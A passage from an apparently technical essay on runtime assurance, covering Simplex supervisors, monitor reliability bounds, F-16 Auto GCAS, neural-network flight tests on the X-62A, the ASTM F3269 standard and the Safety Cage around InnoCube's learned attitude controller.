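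This addresses a weakness in the Simplex proof, which assumes the current state is known. The rover's supervisor read distances directly from sensors, but a car may depend on a neural network to detect obstacles. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the network's mistakes will carry over into the description, and their agenda identifies the problem without fully solving it.

### Protected processor time

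The Simplex proof assumes that the monitor and the backup run in every cycle. If a neural network takes too long and delays them, a correct backup is no use. Sha lists three things that engineers must verify:

- Faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted software.
- The trusted software always runs on time.
- The trusted software works correctly despite every fault that the designers have planned for.

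Partitioning helps with the first two by giving each program its own area of memory and a protected share of processor time. In the 1995 design, each group of programs normally ran in its own memory area. To protect the timing, Sha and colleagues suggested that the operating system could either compare the processor time an untrusted program used with the expected amount or give the safety programs higher priority.

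An executive like Apollo's is still directly useful here, because a scheduler that runs the most urgent work first can keep a slow neural network from delaying the monitor. But Apollo's version would need two changes. First, it would need to be able to interrupt a running program, as modern schedulers can at almost any point. Apollo's jobs had to yield voluntarily, so a network stuck in a loop would have kept the processor until the Night Watchman forced a restart. Second, the backup in a Simplex system needs a high priority, which Apollo's landing guidance did not have.

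Priorities do not help if the operating system crashes. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009) that even a formally verified supervisor is vulnerable to errors in the operating system and processor beneath it. Their System-Level Simplex puts the monitor and the backup on separate hardware, much as the lunar module had a separate abort computer. Abdi and colleagues say that two cores of the same chip may not be separate enough, because a fault in one can disrupt the power or clock settings of both.

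Abdi and colleagues tried to get similar protection from a single processor by restarting it. In each cycle, the backup runs first and places a safe command in the output. The main controller runs next. The monitor runs last and replaces the backup's command with the main controller's only if the main controller's command is also safe. If the main controller hangs, the backup's command is already in the output.

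A watchdog handles more serious failures. It is a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless software keeps resetting it. A small program resets the watchdog only if the backup has finished on time. If the operating system crashes, that program cannot run, and the watchdog restarts the whole computer. The computer then reloads its software from read-only memory, looks up which tasks had finished, and runs the others again.

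This is very close to the Apollo restart, and it too requires that repeating a piece of work do no harm. It also needs spare processor time. In one example, three tasks together used about 77 per cent of the processor and met all their deadlines. A single restart at a bad moment made the slowest task miss its deadline, even though Abdi and colleagues treated the restart itself as instantaneous. When they generated hundreds of random sets of tasks, every set that used less than half of the processor's time could still meet its deadlines after a restart. The lunar module's computer had much less spare time, but its landing program could tolerate a late guidance cycle.

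In a first practical test, Abdi and colleagues ran the system on a model helicopter that could move in three ways. They introduced faults in the control logic, the programs and the operating system, and the helicopter stayed within its safe limits.

Despite the resemblance, none of these papers shows that Simplex derives from the Apollo software. Sha and colleagues say they based the 1995 design on a scheduling theory that gives the most frequent tasks the highest priority, and on the use of different controllers that meet the same requirements. None of the seven references in their report, and none in Sha's 2008 paper, concerns Apollo. Abdi and colleagues cite research from the 1990s and 2000s, mostly on servers and similar systems, for the idea of recovering by restarting. Apollo may have had some influence that these papers don't record, but the evidence supports treating it only as an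 instructive example.

### How much a monitor reduces the risk

The Simplex proof shows that a system is safe if its trusted parts are perfect. In practice, engineers can never be certain that those parts are perfect. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out what engineers can claim when a monitor is only probably perfect.

The problem came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. One depends on about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is simple and hard-wired. An emergency that is difficult for one system is likely to be difficult for the other, so their failures are probably not independent, and their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If each failed once in 1,000 emergencies, both would probably fail together more often than once in a million.

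Littlewood and Rushby avoided this problem by asking a different question about the simpler system. Instead of how often it fails, they asked how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. For a main controller with a monitor, the argument is:

1. A dangerous failure gets through only if the main controller fails and the monitor misses it.
2. A perfect monitor would not miss it, so the monitor must be imperfect.
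3. Whether the monitor is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It does not depend on whether the main controller fails at a particular moment.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The result is an upper limit:

system failure rate ≤ main controller's failure rate × probability that the monitor is imperfect

Suppose that a learned controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its monitor is imperfect. The rate of undetected failures is then at most one in a million hours. The true rate could be much lower, because the calculation assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.

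The limit of one failure in a million hours is an average of two possibilities, not the rate at which every vehicle in a fleet will fail. If all the vehicles use the same monitor, it is either perfect in all of them or imperfect in all of them. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that it is perfect and no failure gets through, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is imperfect and the whole fleet could fail as often as once in 1,000 hours per vehicle.

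The limit also leaves out common-cause failures, such as those caused by a faulty shared sensor, which Littlewood and Rushby add separately. If shared faults cause one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the total rate in the example rises from one per million hours to about one per 91,000. Making the monitor more reliable would then barely reduce the total.

The engineers must also know how often the main controller fails in conditions like those in service, which is hard to establish for a learned controller that may encounter unfamiliar situations. The fallback must work once the monitor has raised the alarm. The monitor must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, a restriction that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues repeat in a later paper on the same limit. A large neural network would be unlikely to qualify.

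False alarms need a separate calculation because a monitor can cause them even when the main controller is working properly. Their rate is at most the probability that the monitor has a flaw that can cause false alarms, multiplied by the rate at which a monitor with such a flaw would raise them, plus the rate of false alarms caused by shared faults. If an unnecessary intervention is dangerous, the monitor has to meet a much stricter standard.

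Finally, the monitor must check for the right thing. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

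A monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 made the opposite kind of mistake in May 1997. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The Airbus A300 had stalled and really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor had worked as specified, so by Littlewood and Rushby's definition it had not failed. They concluded that this kind of monitor was probably the wrong design for that part of the aircraft.

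## Automatic ground avoidance and neural-network pilots on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity above the Arizona desert. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues write that the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took control. The aircraft was then at 8,760 feet and traveling at 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

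Auto GCAS has the parts of a Simplex system. The main controller is the human pilot, whose behaviour nobody can verify. A monitor predicts collisions, and a backup controller performs one simple manoeuvre.

### From prediction to recovery

Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed Auto GCAS from nearly three decades of research, and it entered service in late 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it relies on precise navigation, data on the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map stored on board. Throughout the flight, it repeats a short cycle:

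1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
2. It compares that path with the height of the ground on the stored map.
3. If the path clears the ground, the system does nothing.
4. If any further delay would bring the path into the ground, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g).
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system hands control back to the pilot.

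The pilot can override the manoeuvre. The switching rule is the one Simplex uses, with the pull-up as the backup.

A simplified example shows how late the system can wait. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 177 metres of height during the roll. If its speed stays constant, the height it loses in the pull-up is:

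height lost = (*V*² ÷ *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) ÷ (*n* − 1)]

Here *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *γ* is the dive angle, and *n* is the pull in multiples of gravity. A 5 g pull uses 450 metres, so the system has to act at least 627 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the navigation. If the aircraft could manage only 4 g, the pull-up would use 593 metres, and the aircraft would hit the ground if it began its recovery at 627 metres.

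### Why avoiding collisions came last

The designers of Auto GCAS required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, quote the first requirement as a rule that the recovery "shall not cause harm to pilot, aircraft, or components".

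This order makes sense even for a system meant to avoid collisions, because a fighter is rarely about to hit the ground. The system almost always has no collision to prevent, but it could still interfere with the flight. A sudden pull-up could injure the crew or overstress the aircraft. Even a harmless one could ruin a low-level attack and tempt pilots to switch the system off.

Engineers call an unnecessary or premature intervention a "nuisance". According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), they broadly agree that a recovery is not a nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". A gentler recovery needs more height, so it has to start earlier. In the example above, a 3 g pull would have to start at about 1,050 metres instead of 627, more than two seconds earlier in the dive, when an alert pilot might still be about to pull up without help.

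The system waits until the last moment to intervene. Its designers knew that pilots don't want to hit the ground, so one who has not pulled up by then is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. That inference fails for a neural network, which might dive towards a hillside because of how it was trained, without any malfunction. However, a network won't switch its supervisor off out of annoyance, as a pilot might. Engineers could therefore have the supervisor intervene earlier and more often, if the task allowed it.

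### Saves, misses and needless activations

In development tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. In service, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the higher figures may be more recent. Both pilot counts exceed an earlier forecast of nine pilots saved over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet.

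Three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths have come from flying a working aircraft into the ground. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate, because AFRL and Lockheed Martin publish the crashes the system has prevented without a matching list of those it failed to prevent.

An F-16 crash counts as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the aircraft had the system. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 while its fleet was still waiting for it. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that the defence ministry then asked the head of the US Air Force to speed up the work, and that new flight software became available for testing in July.

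AFRL and Lockheed Martin give no count of needless activations either. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, these can include false alarms during manoeuvres, which disrupt the pilot's work and weaken trust in the system. Pilots still seem to like the system. A writer for Fighter Sweep interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked it. The US Navy is preparing to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

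### Neural networks in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. In December 2022, it became the first full-scale fighter to fly under the control of machine-learning agents. The agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the agents went from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years.

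The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with the two aircraft approaching nose to nose. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Automatic checks and human pilots served as safeguards for the networks. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues explain that the X-62A's simulation system limits experiments to a narrower range of conditions than an F-16 can withstand, which leaves room for a recovery. Its "safety trips" can monitor airspeed, g-force, roll rate, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. If any of these exceeds its limits, the system disconnects the experimental controller and the safety pilot takes over an aircraft that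 handles like an ordinary F-16. The safety pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time.

These checks, like Apollo's hardware detectors, require no knowledge of how the controller works, but they do not fly the recovery. On the X-62A, a human pilot takes over from the software and recovers the aircraft, rather than being rescued by software as the pilot of a standard F-16 would be.

The safety pilots never had to use the disconnect switch during the dogfights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). The Air Force does not appear to have published a count of automatic safety trips, so the total number of interventions is unknown. The lack of human interventions is good evidence about the networks' flying in those engagements but weak evidence about the protection around them, because the pilots did not need to use it.

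### How new software reached the aircraft

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers made changes overnight and flew them the next morning.

An official quoted by AFRL credited the safety trips with letting the team fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. As in the Simplex proof, engineers do not have to analyse each new network in full if the protection around it can handle any command the network issues. Such quick updates may be the greatest practical benefit of runtime assurance for an aircraft whose software normally changes slowly.

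Neural-network pilots still needed testing on the ground. In a later project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin trained an agent to evade missiles using billions of simulated missions, then checked it in a detailed F-16 simulator before putting it on the X-62A. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* reports that the agent took control when it received a simulated missile warning and flew more than 100 test points while a safety crew stood ready to intervene. Students on the project developed algorithms to measure how closely the agent's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation. Such a check could warn engineers that a network was in unfamiliar conditions before the aircraft neared a physical limit.

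In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. They completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. The April flights addressed a gap that *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had identified a year before, the lack of real sensors in the X-62A's flights. The paper had also listed contested environments and uncooperative opponents as missing.

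A parallel test programme that month installed another company's agent and tried out improved safety rules. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the rules were meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. The next upgrade will add a radar. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) describes Air Force plans to use machine learning to process the raw radar data and control the radar directly.

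### A supervisor that pilots tried to defeat

The X-62A has also carried a supervisor that faced deliberate attempts to break its limits, although a human pilot made them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report on five flights in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup command in proportions that depend on how close the aircraft is to a limit:

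command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

*λ* = e^(−*β* × margin)

In each cycle, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest margin that would remain. When the margin is large, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe region, the margin is 0, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. The engineers choose *β*, which sets how sharply control passes from the pilot to the backup.

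The engineers set a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a g-force range of 0.2 to 4 g. They then told the pilot to try to break these limits. In one test the pilot kept rolling towards the boundary for about 25 seconds while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, and the aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary.

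The flights also revealed some of the costs:

- The g-force went slightly over its limit, by a fraction of 1 g, because the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the software's model.
- The aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup.
- Guardrails started to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, so it restricted some flying that was safe.
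- The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Guardrails had no rule to prevent this.

Making the backup take over more firmly would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control near the limits. Singletary and colleagues chose to preserve the pilot's control. They might reasonably have chosen the firmer takeover if a neural network had been flying instead.

So far, the evidence for combining this kind of supervisor with a neural network comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related supervisor to a neural-network pilot in a detailed model of the X-62A. Adjusting the supervisor kept the simulated aircraft within its limits.

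### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The Air Force can approve flights of its own test aircraft, but a civil manufacturer has to satisfy an aviation authority. For airliners, the most serious failures have to be "extremely improbable", which means no more than about one per billion flight hours. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite an estimate that showing an autonomous controller to be safe by traditional means could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

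ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a different approach in 2017 as standard F3269, which at first covered only drones. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers aircraft systems in general. It describes how to build a supervisor around an "unassured" function, meaning one that its developers did not build to traditional aerospace standards. Neural networks would usually count as unassured.

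The standard requires designers to determine the safe boundaries and which dangers the supervisor covers. The supervisor's own components must meet design assurance requirements, so engineers have to develop and check them more rigorously than the unassured function. Designers then turn the standard's provisions into specific requirements for their aircraft and verify those by accepted engineering methods. They therefore have to produce the difficult evidence for the supervisor, which is usually much simpler than the function it supervises.

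The range of hazards a safety system covers matters as much as the quality of its code. Auto GCAS covers only collisions with the ground, so even if it worked perfectly, a designer could not rely on it to avoid other aircraft.

ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative or addition to design-time assurance, which means showing that a component is safe before it flies. It is less clear how much credit regulators will give runtime assurance. ASTM (2021) says it is "anticipated" that the standard will provide a way to accept functions that have been difficult to certify, but the decision belongs to the aviation authorities.

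The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can accept an ASTM standard for general use by publishing a notice. It did so in May 2025 for F3264-24, a standard for small aeroplanes, but required changes (FAA, *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards*, 2025). The FAA does not appear to have published a similar acceptance of F3269. An FAA employee co-wrote *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), a paper on the thinking behind the revision, which suggests interest within the agency but does not commit it to accepting the standard. For now, a manufacturer that follows F3269 should expect to argue for credit on each project.

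### Why other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground

Flight near terrain suits runtime assurance unusually well. The ground doesn't move, so it can be mapped in advance. The aircraft's instruments measure its position, speed and orientation without relying on a learned system. Rolling upright and pulling up will help almost any aircraft that is about to hit the ground, whatever the cause. The monitor therefore requires detailed data about the aircraft and the terrain, but none about the pilot's intentions.

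Most of these advantages are lost when the obstacle is another aircraft. It is not on any map, and its path depends on someone else's decisions. If the 1,200 miles per hour in the X-62A dogfights was the closing speed, the two aircraft would have covered the last 2,000 feet between them in 1.1 seconds. An instant 5 g turn would move one of them only about 100 feet sideways in that time, and a real turn would move it less because the aircraft has to roll first. The other pilot could also turn the same way and cancel the effect. No single manoeuvre is as reliable for avoiding another aircraft as pulling up is for avoiding the ground.

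Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft, which has taken longer to reach service than Auto GCAS, and have combined the two. Singletary and colleagues list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work for Guardrails.

Formation flying is harder in another way, because the aircraft are supposed to be close together. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a proposed test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a leader. They planned three overlapping supervisors: a filter to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft in its airspace, the safety trips, and the safety pilot. The filter's limits had to be stricter than those of the other two. Otherwise, the safety trips or the pilot would end the test before the filter could act.

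They also made the problem much easier. The leader would fly a planned route with only small deviations, and flights would take place by day, in good weather, with no opponent, and high enough to rule out hitting the ground. Even so, the analysis showed that some single faults could mislead both the network and the filter. For example, if the wingman lost its satellite navigation or its data link to the leader, both might lack a reliable measure of the distance between the aircraft.

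Some of the rules were also hard to express as firm limits. A wingman should avoid the leader's jet wash, but crossing it quickly may do no harm, while staying in it could cause a loss of control. The safety pilot should be able to see the leader, but losing sight of it for a few seconds may be acceptable. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues treated these rules as "soft" constraints. The network would learn to follow them in training and the safety pilot would watch for violations, but the filter would not enforce them.

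In combat, even the firm limits could depend on the situation. A pilot evading a real missile might reasonably fly lower or turn harder than training rules allow. A supervisor that enforced those rules could get the aircraft shot down, but relaxing them would require a way to confirm that the missile was real. The supervisor also couldn't use any of these limits to check whether the network was attacking the right target.

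The safety pilot covers many of these gaps on the X-62A, but the Air Force also wants uncrewed fighters, whose last layer of protection has to be software or a person connected by radio. One prototype, the YFQ-42, crashed in April 2026. The manufacturer's president traced the fault to a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

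## A learned attitude controller on the InnoCube satellite

A satellite has no safety pilot, and its operators can usually reach it only while it passes over a ground station. On 30 October 2025, during a pass of about nine minutes, a neural network turned a satellite called InnoCube to a new orientation and held it there. The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built the 4.2-kilogram satellite, which went into orbit in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the network and the conventional software that supervised it, called the Safety Cage.

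The InnoCube flight was the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller on a satellite. The researchers present it as the first on any spacecraft, but a neural network had steered a robot inside the International Space Station five months earlier. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network controlled both the position and the attitude of Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that moves with electric fans.

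### Training the network

InnoCube turns with three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. Once a second, the attitude software reads the sensors, estimates the attitude, runs the controller and sends commands to the wheels.

The network received 39 numbers in each cycle, including the attitude error, the satellite's rotation rates, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field. It received most of these for both the current second and the previous one, so that it could respond to changes in them. It then output a torque command for each of the three wheels. The calculation took about 38 milliseconds on the satellite's microcontroller, leaving most of each second free.

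Djebko and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to raise its score. The network earned the most points for holding the satellite within about 1 degree of its target, and lost points for turning the satellite away from the target, rotating it too fast or changing commands abruptly. The last stage of training alone took a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of flight.

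No simulation matches a real satellite exactly, so the team varied the simulated one during training:

| Simulated quantity | Variation |
|---|---|
| Resistance to turning (moment of inertia) | Up to 15% either way on each axis |
| Rotation at the start of a manoeuvre | Up to 5 degrees per second on each axis |
| Error in cancelling the satellite's own magnetism | Up to 25% on each axis |
| Sensor errors | Random, with a spread 20% wider than in laboratory tests |
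| Lowest and highest points of the orbit | Up to 5 km higher or lower |

### Differences between simulation and orbit

The real reaction wheels had faults that the simulation did not include. After the software switched them on, the wheels could take up to about 20 seconds to respond, and the delay differed between wheels. At speeds below about 350 revolutions per minute (rpm), a wheel sometimes ignored commands for several seconds. The measured speed could also jump by more than 150 rpm when the wheel's actual speed had not changed.

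The satellite was also more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's magnetic field tended to turn it. The team had planned to cancel this effect with two sets of electromagnets but could safely run only one. On the worst axis, one set could cancel about three quarters of the effect, leaving a remainder just within the 25 per cent error used in training.

Djebko and colleagues left the simulation uncorrected to see whether the network could cope without further training. It did, but it turned the satellite more slowly than in simulation. In one experiment it made the same 120-degree turn six times, and each turn took 44 to 96 seconds in orbit, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. The varied training may have helped, but it did not guarantee success, because the variations did not include the wheel faults.

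### Pointing results beside the conventional controller

InnoCube already had a conventional controller, a short formula that commands more torque when the attitude error is larger and less when the satellite is turning towards its target. In December 2025, the team gave both controllers the same two sets of manoeuvres. A manoeuvre succeeded if the error on every axis stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds.

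| Result in orbit | Learned controller | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated turns that succeeded | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Time to settle in those turns | 44 to 96 seconds | 66 to 74 seconds |
| Varied turns that succeeded | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Time to settle in those turns | 52 to 124 seconds | 78 and 134 seconds |
| Error limit at which every turn would have succeeded | 1 degree | 1.8 degrees (repeated), 2 degrees (varied) |

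These results are good evidence that a network trained in simulation can point a real satellite, but they do not show that learning produces better controllers than conventional engineering. InnoCube's original tasks required it to point no more accurately than within 17 degrees, so its engineers had not particularly emphasized the conventional controller's performance, whereas the network was trained to meet the 1-degree limit.

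The published figures suggest that a simple adjustment might have helped the conventional controller. Its largest remaining errors were in roll, the rotation about the satellite's long axis. Once the satellite had almost stopped turning, its roll command was roughly:

torque = 0.2 × 0.00399 × sin(roll error ÷ 2) newton metres

At an error of 2 degrees, the commanded torque is about 0.000014 newton metres. In the team's simulation, the smallest torque a wheel could produce was 0.000015 newton metres, so the real wheel may not have responded until the error was larger. A stronger roll command might have removed much of the error, but nobody appears to have tested this in orbit.

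The Astrobee results also count against the idea that learned controllers generally perform better. In simulation, the robot's standard controller finished its manoeuvres with smaller errors than the network did.

Neither of InnoCube's controllers had an independent measure of where the satellite was pointing. The software estimated the attitude by adding up the rotations measured by a gyroscope, starting from a value the operators had set. If the gyroscope drifted, the satellite could turn away from its target while the recorded error stayed below 1 degree.

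### The limits in the Safety Cage

The Safety Cage follows a design in a machine learning (ML) handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2024). The handbook defines a safety cage as a set of rules that block every path to a catastrophic state. It advises engineers, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", and recommends building the cage from conventional software and hardware.

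For InnoCube, the main danger was spinning too fast. Above 20 degrees per second, the rotation could strain the satellite's flexible antennas, disrupt communication and make its solar panels less effective. The team set four main limits:

| Quantity | Limit during the network's experiments |
|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 rpm on the long axis |
| Change in wheel speed | 100 rpm per second |
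| Satellite's rotation rate | 20 degrees per second on each axis |
| Length of an experiment | 15 minutes |

The software cut back any wheel command that exceeded the first two limits, so they worked partly as a filter. They also limited how fast the satellite could spin. Based on the published masses and wheel sizes, a satellite starting from rest could reach about 12 degrees per second on two axes and 24 on the long axis, so the long axis still needed the separate check on rotation rate.

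The 15-minute limit was partly to save power and partly for safety. In the first tests, operators sent commands live during a pass. Later the satellite ran lists of commands with nobody watching, and the limit restricted how long the network could stay in control. The limit may be hard to keep because the team next wants a network to also use the electromagnets to slow the wheels, which takes more than half an hour.

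A monitoring module ran alongside the control loop and received all the attitude system's telemetry, including raw sensor data, wheel speeds and reported faults. It checked this telemetry against rules that the operators could change by radio. If a value exceeded its limit, the software switched off the active controller and stopped sending commands to the wheels and electromagnets. After a set period, it also turned off the wheels. The satellite then stayed idle until an operator reset it.

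Idling was a good fallback for this satellite, which has solar panels on all four long sides and can collect more power than it uses even while tumbling. The conventional controller was also available, but unlike idling, it needed a working gyroscope and working wheels, either of which might have caused the problem. The limit on wheel speed made idling safer, because a wheel that slows down after losing power passes its spin to the satellite.

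### What the cage shared with the network

The cage was a separate module within the existing attitude software, but it did not have its own computer. The attitude software ran on the same type of microcontroller as the network, and Djebko and colleagues describe no additional processor for the cage. Grzesik, Baumann and colleagues (2021) explain in *InnoCube* that the satellite's operating system can interrupt a running program, so a slow network would not necessarily have delayed the cage. A processor failure could still have stopped both. For more critical systems, ECSS suggests hardware with as little in common as possible.

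The cage almost certainly relied on the same gyroscope as the network, because it checked the satellite's rotation rates in the attitude system's telemetry, and those rates came from gyroscope readings. The 2021 design included two gyroscopes, but the account of the experiments does not mention comparing them.

A gyroscope stuck at zero would therefore have been a common-cause failure. The network would have received no sign that the satellite was turning and might have kept speeding up the wheels, and the rotation check would have found nothing wrong. The limit on wheel speed would still have worked because it used a different sensor.

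The cage had no comparable protection against a slow gyroscope error. Before calibration in orbit, the gyroscope had a constant error of about 0.76 degrees per second on one axis. Without a correction, the attitude estimate would have drifted by about 90 degrees in two minutes, and a controller that followed that estimate would have turned the satellite the wrong way without approaching any of the cage's limits. This risk was acceptable in a short experiment, but such an error could ruin a mission that had to keep an antenna or a telescope on target.

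### Whether a supervisor ever had to act

The network stayed within its limits and never triggered the Safety Cage during its experiments, so the flights did not test whether the cage would have caught a failure in time. A few short experiments on a satellite that could safely tumble are too little evidence that AI can be reliably used in safety-critical missions, though the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) presents their success as proof of this.

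Astrobee's supervisor did have to act during the robot's first attempt to dock, when the robot's position error exceeded the limit set for the network. The software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not establish the cause but suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its position. The standard controller used the same estimate, so a larger error in it might have made the fallback fail too.

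### Comparison with the Apollo computer

Both the Apollo computer and InnoCube compared simple measurements with fixed limits and went to a known state when something exceeded them. They differed in what they measured and in what happened next:

| | Apollo computer | InnoCube |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the response | Computer faults, such as a bad memory word or a program that was stuck, and a lack of storage for jobs | Excessive wheel speed or rotation, among other readings |
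| Immediate response | Cleared the queues of work, and after a hardware fault the outputs too | Switched off the controller and stopped all commands |
| Next step | Restored the engine command and resumed protected work | Stayed idle and later turned off the wheels |
| Who restored normal operation | The software, within seconds | An operator on the ground |
| Main risk of the response | Restarting repeatedly because the fault was still there | Staying idle when the satellite was needed |
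| Use in flight | Five restarts during the Apollo 11 landing | None during the network's experiments |

InnoCube's checks resembled Apollo's delta-V monitor more than its restart detectors, because they measured the satellite's motion. They could therefore catch a dangerous spin, but the engineers had to know how much rotation the satellite could withstand.

Apollo's restart protection let the computer keep running the same programs, which was useful when the fault had passed. Copps noted that the computer could not show in flight which of its six hardware detectors had tripped, and that several restarts close together would turn on additional warning lights. The crew could then decide whether to keep using the computer. InnoCube avoided repeated restarts by waiting for its operators, who could study the telemetry before trying again.

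A descending lander cannot safely wait with its engine off. If the Apollo 11 computer had shut down the engine and stayed idle at the last alarm, when the lander was 770 feet up and descending at 27 feet per second, it would have hit the surface about 13 seconds later at roughly 94 feet per second (64 miles per hour).

The ECSS handbook uses a Moon landing as an example. A learned program estimates the lander's height so that the engine can fire at the right time, and a conventional program makes its own estimate. The system gives more weight to the conventional estimate as the lander nears the surface, even though that estimate may be less precise. The handbook also warns that switching from a learned program to its backup can take a craft through other unsafe states, so engineers have to check the transition as well as the backup.

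## The 2023 Cruise collision and supervisors that rely on learned perception

InnoCube's Safety Cage checked rotation rates and wheel speeds, which simple sensors measure directly. A supervisor for a self-driving car also needs to know where people and other vehicles are. The car's perception software works this out from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), usually with neural networks. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) because its software had misjudged where she was.

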